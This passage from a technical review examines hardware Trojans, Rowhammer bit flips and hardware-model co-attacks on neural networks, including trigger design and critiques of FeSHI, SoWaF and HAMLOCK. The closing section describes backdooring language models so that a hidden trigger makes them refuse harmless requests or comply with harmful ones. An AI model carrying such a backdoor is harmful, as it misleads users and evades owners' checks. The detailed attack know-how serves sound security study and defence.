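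Mohammed and colleagues also suggest that designers can use such results to decide which nodes can be left untrusted. This works only if the attacker makes a mild change. Redrawing the weights ruined the output whichever layer was attacked, so on this evidence no layer of LeNet or AlexNet is safe on an untrusted node without some check, such as having a second device repeat the computation.

### Shuffling channels inside the circuit

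*SoWaF* (Odetola and Hasan, 2021), short for "shuffling of weights and feature maps", moved the corruption from software into a circuit. The attacker is again an outside company that designs the circuits for the middle layers. The trigger is a rare value at one position in the layer's own output. When that value appears, the circuit uses the correct weights in the wrong order, so a kernel meant for one channel operates on another. In a pooling layer, which has no weights, the circuit shuffles the output channels instead.

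This is similar to the rearranged row in the small example, but it leaves the stored weights unchanged, so comparing them with the originals would not reveal it. To illustrate the damage, Odetola and Hasan shuffled the channels of one small convolution, which changed 72% of its output values by more than 95%.

The researchers built the Trojan into each of five layers in two networks, LeNet and a variant for small colour photographs, and compared the circuits with clean ones. The Trojan increased delay by at most 0.61%. In the first convolutional layer of LeNet, it required 0.61% more lookup tables (small elements that perform logic) and 1.5% more flip-flops (which store single bits), but no extra memory blocks.

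Later convolutional layers have more channels to shuffle, and shuffling them took much more additional memory. LeNet's second convolutional layer needed 26% more memory blocks. In the third, the number of blocks rose from 42 to 162, an increase of 285%, while lookup tables fell by 34% and flip-flops by 41%. The design software had probably moved the weights from general logic into memory so that the circuit could read them in a different order. The paper's summary gives the increase in logic as below 2.36%, but its results include a 3.2% rise in flip-flops for one layer of the second network.

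Even a fourfold increase in memory may go unnoticed by the owner, because only the designer has both versions of the circuit to compare. An owner who receives one finished bitstream can check that it fits the chip and meets the agreed limits, but an inefficient clean design could use just as much memory.

The larger gap in the evidence is that Odetola and Hasan do not report any accuracy. For the Trojan in the first layer, they fed in five sets of 200 images, and the trigger fired between 5 and 9 times per set. Even if the network misclassified every image that fired the trigger, accuracy would fall by only 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points. The trigger depends on the image, so the same image should set it off every time, although they describe the attack as completely random. The experiments show that such a circuit needs few extra hardware resources in some layers. It plausibly causes misclassification,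 given what redrawn weights do to LeNet, but the paper does not measure this.

### Flipping stored bits while the device runs

An attacker can also corrupt a layer's weights without owning the node or designing its chip. Working memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program reads the same rows often enough, cells in neighbouring rows lose charge and some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. The program needs no permission to write to the neighbouring rows, so an ordinary app could in principle damage a neural network that shares its memory. Modern chips include protection against this, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

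The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. In the 16-bit format that many networks use, flipping one exponent bit can multiply a number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Flipping one of the lowest bits changes a weight by a fraction of a percent. Lin and colleagues showed both effects on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card in the Toronto experiment mentioned earlier. They found eight bits they could flip and tried four of them on five image classifiers. Two of the flips hit the exponent and cut every classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. The other two had almost no effect. Two other Nvidia card models showed no flips.

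In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped up to 100,000 randomly chosen sign bits in image classifiers without a consistent loss of accuracy. Flipping the sign bits of ten large weights in the first few layers, however, reduced accuracy by more than 60% in 43 of 48 classifiers. In ShuffleNetV2, a small network, a single flip in the first ten layers reduced accuracy by 93.9%, compared with 0.01% for a single flip in the last ten.

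This seems to contradict Mohammed and colleagues, whose sign flips did the most harm in the last layer, but they flipped all the weights in a layer. Flipping all the weights in the last layer reverses the whole ranking of classes, while flipping only one slightly changes the score of one class. A single flipped weight in an early kernel distorts a feature at every position in the image, and all the later layers depend on that feature.

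Language models can be just as fragile. Galil and colleagues flipped two sign bits in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, and its accuracy on 50 mathematics problems fell from 78% to 0%. Both bits were in the first few blocks, which might well sit on the same device in a split model. They caution that their attack may be weaker when an attacker can write to only part of a model, because it searches all the weights for the best targets. An attacker would still be able to reach most of those targets from a node that holds early layers, but might not from one that holds only late layers.

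These attackers still need to read the weights to find good targets. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. Small devices usually store weights as 8-bit integers, so one flip changes a weight by at most 128 steps, but biases typically stay in a 32-bit format, where one flip can change a value by up to about two billion steps. A flip at a random place in these 32-bit values cut the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet18, by a median of 75 percentage points, while a random flip in its 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero.

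The attacker therefore needs to know the model's architecture but not its weights. On a real server, Abumandour and colleagues reduced the accuracy of six small and medium-sized classifiers and four language models to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing in the median run. The attack took about half a minute. Retraining the model during operation offered limited protection because it changes the values but not which of them have high precision.

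Making the model fail only when a trigger appears is harder. *TBT* was the first attack to do this to a deployed model by flipping bits in memory, according to its 2019 paper, but it needed 84 precise flips for a small classifier. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) present OneFlip, an attack that needs only one flip for full-precision models. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-flip attack for models with 8-bit or similar weights.

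One flip is an optimistic count, because hammering a memory row usually flips other bits too. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated OneFlip on three memory modules and found that its success depended heavily on the module. On the worst one for the small classifier ResNet-20, only 66.7% of triggered images got the attacker's chosen class, and clean accuracy fell from 90% to 64.2%. The paper's own method first maps which bits a module can flip, then plans the backdoor around all of them. It reached an attack success rate of about 90% on all three modules, with clean accuracy above 83%.

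Part of that success comes from the trigger, a patch that covers about a tenth of the image. When Roy and colleagues kept the weights out of vulnerable memory, the patch alone still produced the chosen class in 49% to 62% of cases. The flipped bits added 33 to 41 percentage points. The method also requires the complete model, which an attacker with one layer of a split network doesn't have. *TFL* (2026) comes closer to a single-layer attack. Its main experiments on language models flip at most 50 bits, all in the last layer. In a split network, attacking the last layer would mean attacking the node that produces the final output.

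None of these experiments used a network split across devices, so it is unknown how well the attacks work from a single node. The experiments still give another reason to doubt that nodes 1 and 5 are safe, since an honest owner's phone may run someone else's software. The damage is also hard to investigate afterwards because the flips exist only in working memory, and reloading the model from storage restores the correct weights.

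Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and Lin and colleagues found that turning it on slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%. Roy and colleagues suggest storing the weights away from the parts of memory where bits can flip. Those parts made up 7.1% to 60.9% of the memory on their three modules. Losing more than half the memory would be a serious drawback for devices that split a neural network because they have too little of it.

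## Trigger design, and triggers built from rare internal values

An owner would soon notice a layer that misclassified every image, so a Trojan that causes misclassification needs a trigger.

A trigger is a yes-or-no function of what the Trojan can observe. In node 3 of the LeNet example, a Trojan can observe the incoming feature map x₂, the weights of layer 3, the output x₃, the number of images so far and perhaps the supply voltage. If h stands for all these observations up to the present, the trigger is a function t with

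- t(h) = 1 when the payload should act
- t(h) = 0 at all other times

The Trojan has no access to the digit itself, so it can fire whenever the camera captures a 7 only if something in x₂ or x₃ reliably distinguishes 7s from other digits.

A trigger is combinational if it depends only on values present at the same moment, and sequential if it also needs a memory of earlier ones, as *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) explains. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (2016) distinguishes the trigger condition, an event, from the trigger signal, the wire that switches the payload on. A defender can look for the condition by trying many inputs, or for the wire by inspecting the design.

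### Where the condition comes from

Every kind of trigger requires an attacker who can alter the node's circuit or, in some attacks, its software. The table lists what else each kind requires.

| Source of the trigger | Further access needed | Does the attacker control when it fires? |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | none | no, it acts from the first image |
| Counter or clock | none | only in advance |
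| Sequence of events | knowledge of how the events appear at the node | yes, if the attacker can cause the events |
| Rare internal value | samples of the layer's ordinary values | usually not |
| Pattern placed in the input | a way to put the pattern in front of the sensor | yes |
| Outside signal | a pin, sensor or power line that the attacker can reach | yes |

An always-on Trojan has no trigger circuit, so its payload must be inconspicuous, as *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) notes. This design suits a Trojan that leaks data through small changes in current or temperature, but it is poorly suited to causing misclassification because the errors would show up in the first accuracy test.

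A counter can trigger a Trojan after a large number of clock cycles, which *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls a time bomb. Ahmed and colleagues use counters in their compiler attack. An ordinary timer always fires at its set time, but *Non-Deterministic Timers for Hardware Trojan Activation*, by Imeson, Nejati and colleagues, studies timers with a random element. With either kind, the attacker has to commit to the attack before the device is delivered. A counter that loses its count when the power goes off might never reach its target in a device that is switched off every night.

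A sequence trigger fires only after several events occur in the right order. *TroPUF* (2026) studies Trojans in circuits that identify a chip by its tiny manufacturing differences. One of its triggers advances a step each time the next of three specific inputs arrives and resets after any wrong input. If each input had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the right one, the odds of getting three in a row by chance would be one in a billion, but someone who knows the sequence can supply it at will.

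The most basic trigger in *Hu-Fu* (2018), an attack that combines a specially trained network with altered hardware, is an outside signal sent over a single wire to one of the chip's pins. *Hu-Fu* also lists voltage and sensor triggers. These give precise control, but the attacker needs a way to affect the device's surroundings at the right moment.

Rare internal values are harder to classify. An attacker usually can't make a particular value appear in the middle of a network, but can with enough knowledge of the earlier layers. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) demonstrates this on a network whose neurons send brief pulses instead of numbers. The trigger is a 10-millisecond pattern of alternating pulses and pauses at one neuron in an early layer. The researchers computed a 15-millisecond input that makes this neuron produce the pattern. The Trojan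 then keeps the neuron permanently active.

### Dormant in tests, active in use

If the attacker can't control when the trigger fires, its firing rate has to satisfy two opposing demands. Let r be the firing rate. The chance that a Trojan stays dormant through T independent test images is

(1 − r)ᵀ

and the expected number of firings in N images of real use is rN. A low r helps with testing, but it also gives the attacker fewer errors.

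A Trojan can stay dormant during testing and still fire in use if the device will process far more images than the testers did. Suppose the testers use 10,000 images, and a camera then classifies one image per second, or about 31.5 million a year. If each image has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the Trojan, it has a 99% chance of staying dormant throughout the tests and then fires about 32 times a year. If each image has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance of staying dormant throughout the tests falls to about 0.005%.

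But 32 errors at unpredictable moments would do little to help an attacker get past a warehouse camera on a particular night. They might suit an attacker who wants a product to seem unreliable, or who targets a system where any single error does serious damage.

Counters, sequences, input patterns and outside signals avoid much of this conflict, because the condition can be absent during testing and present in use. A counter set to fire after 20,000 images never fires in a test of 10,000. Checking a chip design for every possible malicious change would take an infeasible amount of computation, according to *Bomberman*, a study of hardware time bombs by Trippel, Shin and colleagues.

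Testers also have to notice when the trigger fires. A digit classifier with 99% accuracy makes about 100 ordinary mistakes in 10,000 images, so a few more caused by the trigger would not stand out in the overall score. To find them, the testers would have to compare every answer with that of a clean copy of the network.

### Sequence triggers and memory Trojans in neural networks

Researchers had designed several triggers for neural-network hardware before FeSHI, the attack on outsourced middle layers mentioned earlier. *Sequence Triggered Hardware Trojan in Neural Network Accelerator* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes one that uses a sequence of events. According to Odetola and colleagues, the attacker needs the full architecture to design such a sequence, and the events may never occur if the attacker lacks information about some layers, particularly the first or last. This objection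 is fair for a sequence of internal events, but it applies less to a sequence of ordinary images, such as the one in *Stealthy and Flexible Trojan in Deep Learning Framework*, a software attack that works with any model and doesn't change its weights. Each image in that sequence is clean, so examining them one at a time would reveal nothing.

In *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), Zhao, Hu and colleagues put their Trojan in the memory controller, the circuit that carries data between an accelerator and its external memory. Their attacker doesn't know the model and can't alter the compiler. The attack is difficult because the controller handles a stream of unlabelled numbers, and the input image makes up only about 1% of that stream or less.

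The Trojan finds the image from the pattern of memory traffic. An accelerator tends to write to external memory near the end of each layer, so bursts of writes mark the layer boundaries. Fully connected layers read huge numbers of weights and write few results, so their ratio of reads to writes is much higher than that of convolutional layers. When that ratio suddenly drops, the network has probably finished one image and begun the next, so the Trojan checks the data that follows.

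The trigger image is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The controller processes it in pieces of 8 × 8 pixels and reduces each piece to black and white. It picks a piece with a certain share of black as its reference and counts how many later pieces closely match it. If enough pieces match, the payload activates and sets parts of the feature maps to zero. A fractal still matches itself after resizing or cropping, and the trigger worked every time in tests with noise, scaling, cropping and rotations of up to five degrees.

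Zhao and colleagues also measured how often natural pictures set off the trigger by accident. For the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, they report a rate of 0.0002 in their table but about 0.2%, ten times higher, in their text. The table's figure is more plausible, because the Trojan never fired on ImageNet when it required matches to two different reference pieces. If the two checks are independent, the accidental rate for both together should be the square of the single rate, which predicts about 0.05 firings across ImageNet for a rate of 0.0002 and about five for 0.2%.

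A longer version, *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), argues that image triggers give the attacker better control than circuit events do. But the same design would be hard to use in a split network. Node 3 never handles the image, and node 1 runs only a convolutional layer, so that node's traffic would not show the drop in the ratio that the Trojan uses to detect where an image begins.

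### How FeSHI chooses its trigger

FeSHI is designed for this position in the middle of a network. In *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures*, Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan (2019) built a similar trigger for a network on one device. As a defence, they suggested giving the layers to several unrelated designers, expecting that no designer would then know enough to build an effective Trojan. Two years later, the same three researchers and two others published FeSHI, which attacks a network divided in this way.

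A malicious designer of the middle layers can learn which values are normal by studying the small validation set of feature maps that the owner supplies for checking the circuit.

The designer proceeds in four steps:

1. Run the samples through the circuit and collect all the values that the chosen layer outputs.
2. Calculate their mean and standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely they spread.
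3. Choose a band of values more than 3σ from the mean.
4. Count how many samples would set off the trigger, and choose another band if there are too many.

In the first convolutional layer of LeNet, the 3σ limits were about −441 and 450, so σ was about 149. Odetola and colleagues compared the limits from sets of 100, 200 and 500 digit images with those from a set of 1,000 to check whether a small set gives reliable limits. The limits differed by at most 4.5%. The biggest difference came from the sets of 500, even though they should have been the most accurate.

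FeSHI has three variants, which differ in how many output values the trigger monitors. The first layer of LeNet outputs 6 channels of 24 × 24 values. The layer-wise variant checks all 3,456 of them and fires if any value is in the band. The channel-wise variant checks the 576 values of one channel, and the index-wise variant checks a single value at a fixed position.

Another version, which the researchers call dynamic, changes its band. The designer stores five bands, and for each image the circuit picks one using a pseudo-random number generator seeded with a value from the layer's input. The choice is hard to predict for someone who doesn't know the circuit, but if the generator restarts for each image, the same image always selects the same band.

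### How often would such a trigger fire?

Suppose each value has a probability p of being in the band, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of m monitored values is in it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

For p = 0.00001, this gives the predictions in the table. The last column shows what Odetola and colleagues measured for the first layer of LeNet, using five sets of 200 digit images.

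| Variant | Values monitored | Predicted firing rate | Predicted firings per 200 images | Measured firings per 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | 3,456 | 3.4% | 6.8 | 10 to 20 |
| Channel-wise | 576 | 0.57% | 1.1 | 4 to 15 |
| Index-wise | 1 | 0.001% | 0.002 | 0 to 5 |

The formula shows why the attacker has to choose such a narrow or distant band. In a normal distribution, about 0.27% of values are more than 3σ from the mean, or about nine of the 3,456 values per image. A layer-wise trigger that used everything beyond 3σ would therefore fire on practically every image.

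Measured and predicted counts differ most for the index-wise trigger, and no value of p removes the difference. To match the middle of the layer-wise range (15 firings in 200 images), p would have to be about 0.000023. The index-wise trigger would then fire about once in 44,000 images, but it fired up to five times in 200.

The assumption of independence is the most likely source of the discrepancy. Neighbouring outputs of a convolution depend on overlapping patches of the image. In this layer, two adjacent outputs share 20 of their 25 pixels, so a bold pen stroke tends to produce several extreme values in the same image. Concentrating these values in fewer images lowers the layer-wise rate. Outputs near the edge also usually cover only blank background, while those near the centre often cover ink, so a trigger placed near the centre can fire much more often than the average suggests. The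 designer may also have used a different band for each variant, as the paper doesn't report the bands used for these counts.

### A payload that sets values to zero

When the trigger fires, FeSHI's payload replaces some of the layer's output values with zero and passes the rest on. Odetola and colleagues measured how many zeros it takes to make LeNet fail.

| Loss of accuracy | Share of values set to zero, convolutional layer 1 | Share of values set to zero, convolutional layer 2 |
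|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 38% |
| 50% | 67% | 63% |
| 90% | 92% | 88% |

LeNet tolerates a lot of missing data. When more than a quarter of the first feature map is missing, the network gets about one more answer in ten wrong. A 90% loss leaves it close to guessing, which matches the earlier calculation for a node that always sends the same array.

These losses apply only to images on which the payload acts, so overall accuracy falls by roughly the loss multiplied by the firing rate. For example, a 90% loss on 5% to 10% of images lowers overall accuracy by 4.5 to 9 percentage points.

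The researchers needed the whole network to obtain these figures, because they could measure the accuracy lost to the zeros only from its final outputs. The attacker in their scenario has only the middle layers and can't repeat the measurement. They could instead set nearly all the values in the feature map to zero, and Odetola and colleagues zeroed 90% of them in their later hardware tests. This guarantees damage but makes the feature map conspicuous to anyone who looks at it.

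The 2019 Trojan from the same laboratory had a different payload. After the trigger fired, it replaced the next input image with one stored in memory and then reset itself. This resembles the replay of an old feature map described earlier, but it ran on a single device and replaced the image rather than a feature map. Its trigger monitored a fully connected layer, using bands between 3σ and 4σ, and fired on 20 of 1,000 images.

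### Is the attack as stealthy as the paper claims?

The layer-wise variant fired on 5% to 10% of images, which is not rare, although Odetola and colleagues describe a "very low probability of triggering". Even at the 5% rate, an owner who ran 100 new feature maps through the circuit and compared its outputs with correct ones would have more than a 99% chance of seeing the trigger fire at least once. The index-wise variant fired on at most 2.5% of images in any set and would be harder to catch. The camera example's firing rate of one in a million is far below any rate the paper measured.

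The small validation set makes such a rate hard to achieve deliberately. If an attacker counts no firings in 100 samples, the true rate could still be almost 3%, because a trigger with that rate has about a 5% chance of not firing on any of 100 images. An attacker can easily estimate σ from 100 samples, since each one supplies thousands of values, but needs many more to verify that a trigger is rare. The researchers aimed only for a rate of at most 10%.

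They also present the varying counts as evidence that the attack is random and therefore hard to detect, but ordinary sampling explains the variation. If a trigger fires on 7.5% of images, sets of 200 will contain 15 firings on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.7. We would therefore expect counts between 10 and 20 from any such fixed trigger on different images.

Odetola and colleagues also understate FeSHI's hardware overhead in the abstract, where they report up to 2% more lookup tables and less than 1% more resources overall. In the paper's detailed results for LeNet, every version needs between 4.99% and 6.83% more lookup tables. Processing time rises by as much as 7.15%, from 5.96 to 6.39 milliseconds per image at the board's clock speed. The number of memory blocks and multipliers doesn't change.

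Results for the second network, a LeNet variant for colour photographs, are closer to the abstract's claims. Trojans with a fixed band add 2.9% to 4.48% more lookup tables. Those with a changing band add at most 1.74%, and one infected circuit is 3.17% smaller than the clean one. Another, with an index-wise Trojan in the last attacked layer, has exactly the same size, speed and power consumption as the clean design. A working Trojan should leave some difference, so this could be a copying error, or the design software may have removed the Trojan as unnecessary logic.

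Monitoring fewer values saves time but hardly any circuitry. In LeNet's first layer, the index-wise variant checks one value and needs 2,078 extra lookup tables, while the layer-wise variant checks 3,456 values and needs 2,281. Most of the extra circuitry must therefore belong to parts that all variants share, such as the payload. As with SoWaF, however, the owner has no clean circuit to compare it against.

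### Do feature maps follow a bell curve?

The paper's argument that feature maps follow a normal distribution fails at several points. The paper claims that the weights and inputs are both normally distributed and that, by a theorem of Cramér, their convolution is too.

Cramér's theorem works in the opposite direction, stating that if the sum of two independent random quantities is normal, each of the two must be normal. It also doesn't cover multiplication, and a convolution multiplies weights by inputs before adding the results. The product of two independent normal quantities with mean zero has a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one.

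The premises are doubtful too. Weights may start out as random draws from a normal distribution, but training changes them, and they are fixed by the time the network runs. An image of a handwritten digit is mostly blank background with some bright strokes, so its pixel values are not normally distributed. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they can't be normally distributed either.

A different theorem, the central limit theorem, gives the claim some support. It says that a sum of many independent quantities, none of which dominates, is approximately normal under fairly general conditions. Each convolution output is a sum of many products, and the histograms that Odetola and colleagues plot for LeNet do look roughly bell-shaped. But the approximation is usually worst in the tails, far from the mean, and FeSHI's trigger depends entirely on the tails. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's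 inequality guarantees only that at most one value in nine lies 3σ or more from the mean.

The attack still works despite this mistake, because the designer counts how often each band would fire on the samples, and that count is valid whatever the shape of the distribution. But the designer can't reliably predict very low firing rates from a formula, which is the only way to predict them with just 100 samples.

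### Two defences against FeSHI

Odetola and colleagues propose two defences but test neither. One is to test the outsourced circuit with outliers, which are inputs that produce unusually large or small values. A trigger that responds to such values should then activate during testing.

An owner could produce outliers easily. Apart from the biases, a convolution's output grows in proportion to its input, so feeding in the same feature map at gradually increasing strength pushes the output values further into the tails. If the steps are small enough, the values will pass through even a narrow band there. The correct outputs are easy to calculate, so any sudden block of zeros would stand out. The owner has to allow for the largest number the circuit can represent, because even a clean circuit gives wrong results above it.

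FeSHI's changing band is meant to defeat such tests. With five equally likely bands, a test that puts the monitored value in one of them fires the trigger only one time in five. But after 14 such tests with independent choices of band, the chance that all of them miss the trigger is below 5%. Against the layer-wise variant, a single feature map with extreme values in all five bands would fire the trigger, whichever band the circuit selected.

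The other defence is to give the designer validation data unrelated to the real task. A circuit that multiplies and adds correctly will do so for any numbers, so the samples don't have to come from real images. The attacker would then choose a band from the wrong distribution. In 2019, Odetola and colleagues suggested a simple form of this, in which the owner multiplies the pixels of the validation images by random factors.

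If the substitute values are larger than the real ones, the band will probably be so far out that the trigger never fires. If they are smaller, the band may lie among ordinary values. For instance, if the substitute values are half as large as the real ones, a band just beyond 3σ of the substitutes is only about 1.5σ from the real mean. A layer-wise trigger using that band would fire on almost every image and expose the Trojan in its first test.

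However, the designer also uses the samples to decide how many bits each number needs, so if the range of unrelated samples is too small, even a clean circuit could fail on real images. The owner can reduce this risk by specifying the required range separately, but this would show the attacker roughly where the extremes are. Using unrelated data also defends only against triggers that depend on the layer's values. A trigger based on a counter or an outside signal would fire just as reliably even if the designer had never seen a realistic feature map.

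## Triggers that the attacker places in the input

FeSHI's attacker can't choose which images set off the Trojan or which wrong answers follow. An attacker who wants a camera to read any digit as an 8 whenever a small sticker is in view has to control both. The Trojan needs a value that reveals the sticker regardless of the digit or handwriting. The payload must then produce an 8, and a payload that only ruins the feature map will do that about one time in ten. If one circuit recognises the sticker and another changes the answer, the two also have to communicate.

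Making a chosen input pattern produce a chosen result takes much more access than causing random errors, which an attacker can do without knowing anything about the model. As Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evil from Within*, the attacker must know the model even when the attack is entirely in hardware.

### Recognising a single image

Joseph Clements and Yingjie Lao described one of the first hardware Trojans for neural networks in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, the 2018 design mentioned earlier. Their attacker works somewhere in the chip's supply chain and knows the architecture and all the weights, but has no training or test data. The method has four steps:

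1. Choose an image and run it through the network as far as one chosen layer. The values that enter this layer become the trigger.
2. Calculate how strongly each of the layer's output values affects each logit.
3. Change the most influential value, and repeat until the remaining layers give the wrong answer.
4. Design a circuit that recognises the trigger values and makes these changes.

The second and third steps adapt a known technique that fools a network by changing as few pixels as possible. They make the changes inside the network and leave the image as it is.

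Clements and Lao tested the method on two seven-layer networks, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs. In their detailed results, forcing the digit network to output a chosen digit required altering 0.39% of the neurons in its fifth layer, or about 23 of 5,880. In the abstract, they put this at 0.03%, or about two neurons, but the detailed results give that figure for an attack in which any wrong answer counts as success.

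Forcing a chosen digit took about thirteen times as many changes in this layer as causing any error, but slightly fewer in the second and fourth layers. The number of changes also depended on the trigger image. When the trigger was random noise instead of a realistic digit, altering about five neurons in the fifth layer was enough to force a chosen class.

The Trojan changed none of the networks' answers on the test images. However, Clements and Lao only sketched the circuits and ran their experiments in software. Their trigger is also specific to one image, because it consists of the internal values that the whole image produces. If the attacker put the same sticker on a different digit, those values would change and the Trojan would not activate.

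### HAMLOCK: a model that signals and a chip that acts

HAMLOCK, the hardware vendor's attack introduced earlier, avoids this limit by using the model's own weights to recognise the pattern, so the circuit only has to check whether one or a few neurons have a high value.

The simplest version uses one neuron in the first layer. Amgain and colleagues set its weights to zero everywhere except where the sticker will appear, so the rest of the image can't affect the neuron. The sticker must be bright where the remaining weights are positive and dark where they are negative. The attacker can adjust either the weights or the sticker to make them match.

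For example, a neuron with the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2 can detect a sticker of four pixels. With black as 0 and white as 1, the pattern white, black, white, black gives a weighted sum of 5, the highest possible. An all-white patch gives 2 and an all-black patch gives 0. With a bias of −4 and ReLU, the neuron outputs 1 for the matching sticker and 0 for the other two patches.

A defender might inspect the first layer closely, so a second version of the attack uses three neurons in three randomly chosen layers. The attacker can't match weights to pixels directly in deeper layers, so Amgain and colleagues compared about 100 images with and without the sticker, picked neurons that already responded differently, and strengthened the difference. A single such neuron was unreliable, with an attack success rate of 74% in one test, so the trigger circuit requires high values from all three.

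When the trigger circuit detects the signal, a second circuit adds a large constant to the logit of the attacker's class. On a chip without these circuits, the same model classifies images with the sticker correctly. It assigned at most 0.6% of them to the attacker's class.

Amgain and colleagues tested LeNet on handwritten digits, and two larger networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on the other datasets.

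| Dataset | Largest loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) | Attack success rate, one neuron | Attack success rate, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1.0 | 100% | 96.8–97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1.8 | 100% | 93.6–96.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 2.8 | 100% | 93.0–97.0% |

The sticker measured 3 × 3 pixels, about 1% of a digit image and 0.02% of an ImageNet image. Clean accuracy was the same with and without the Trojan circuits, so this trigger, unlike FeSHI's layer-wise trigger, must have fired rarely, if ever, on ordinary images.

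The circuits added at most 0.10% to the chip's area because the model itself performs most of the computation for the attack. They increased power use by at most 0.05% for LeNet and ResNet-18, but by up to 3.4% for VGG-16, whose accelerator used very little power to begin with. These figures are estimates from design software, not measurements of a finished chip.

### What the model scanners missed

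Amgain and colleagues also ran HAMLOCK's models through two tools for finding backdoors: Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that sends images to one class, and MNTD, which looks for statistical signs of tampering. Neither tool ever flagged the models, but both also missed DFBA, an ordinary backdoor held entirely in the weights, so the result is no evidence that moving half of the attack into the chip helped the attack evade these tools.

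The comparison is more informative for IBD-PSC and TED, which use full access to the model to detect suspicious images. A common measure for such tools is the AUC, the probability that a triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The two tools had AUCs of 0.89 to 1.00 for DFBA and 0.47 to 0.51 for HAMLOCK.

These tests used the model without the malicious chip, so it classified images with the sticker correctly and there was no misbehaviour to find. Testing the model and chip together is harder on the attack, because the wrong answers appear. Even then, STRIP and BBCaL, two tools that need only inputs and outputs, did little better than guessing. They did about as badly on DFBA, so they may be poor at detecting this kind of sticker. Of the tools tested, only IBD-PSC and TED catch an ordinary backdoor almost every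 time, although Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports this result for the tools as a group.

Retraining didn't remove the backdoor either. The single-neuron version kept its 100% success rate, and the three-neuron version stayed above 89%, even when the defender had examples with the real sticker. On untampered hardware, the network already gives the right answer for an image with the sticker, so retraining on such images doesn't push it to unlearn the signal.

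HAMLOCK leaves altered weights in the model, which an owner who has the original model could in principle find. Warnecke and colleagues avoided this by leaving the stored model unchanged. They put a Trojan into a commercial accelerator design, where it detects the target model's weights as they stream into the chip and replaces 30 of them. The replacements form a complete backdoor, which made the system classify a stop sign bearing the trigger pattern as a right-of-way sign. The pattern covered 6.25% of the image, and the Trojan increased the circuit's size by 0.24%.

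A checksum of the stored model would not detect the attack, but the attacker needs access during manufacture and again once the device is in use. Chip makers rarely know which model a customer will run, so the Trojan ships without replacement weights. Someone must later extract the model from a device in use, calculate the replacements and load them, for example through a software update or in a car workshop. The demonstration also used a small network, with only about 43,500 weights if 30 weights are 0.069% of the total.

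### Extending the attack to language models

Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's creators, told Help Net Security that he expected its method of monitoring activations, the values inside a network, to carry over to language models, although the payload would have to vary. He has since co-authored a paper on that extension, *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026), in which both halves of the attack needed a new design.

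In a language model, a trigger word can appear anywhere in the text, so a signal neuron has to respond to it in every context, which requires a larger change to the weights. Increasing the gap between the neuron's high and normal values raised detection of the trigger from 78.9% to 98.3%, but it also made the signal easier to discover. The AUC of WeightWatch, a tool that looks for the effects of altered weights, rose from 0.60 to 0.97.

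The new trigger compares activations with one another instead of looking for a high value. A rule might require that value 12 is greater than value 340 and that value 77 is less than value 5. The circuit checks up to eight such comparisons for each token and fires only if all of them hold. No single value has to be unusual, and the order stays the same if all the values grow or shrink by the same factor.

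Each comparison holds for roughly half of ordinary inputs. If eight were independent, all eight would hold for one token in 256, and a 50-token prompt would set off the Trojan by accident about 18% of the time. To avoid this, the researchers looked for comparisons that exclude different ordinary inputs, then edited one layer slightly to separate triggered tokens from the rest. In tests, the Trojan activated on 98% to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger and on 0.7% to 1.7% of those that didn't.

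A payload that adds a constant to a logit can force a single word but not a coherent answer. To produce a coherent answer, the researchers edited the weights of two or three later layers so that the attacker's response follows when a few internal values take on a combination that ordinary text is very unlikely to produce. When the trigger fires, the circuit writes this combination into those layers once, and the model generates the rest of the response without further help. In one test, this took 20 stored numbers. A simpler payload, which pushed the activations directly towards a refusal, succeeded in about 27% of cases with 100 stored numbers and about 82% with 2,048.

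The researchers tried three tasks. In the sentiment task, the model responds that it doesn't like the topic of the prompt. In the refusal task, it answers a harmless request with "No." In the jailbreak task, it complies with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The table gives the attack success rate in percent with the Trojan active, followed in brackets by the rate for the same edited model on hardware without the Trojan.

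| Model (number of weights) | Sentiment | Refusal | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 93.7 (3.4) | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-3B (3 billion) | 96.7 (0.5) | 99.9 (3.3) | 82.4 (3.1) |
| Llama-2-7B (7 billion) | 90.1 (1.2) | 99.7 (9.4) | 82.0 (0.0) |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B (16 billion) | 89.3 (1.1) | 93.0 (2.8) | 69.2 (13.2) |
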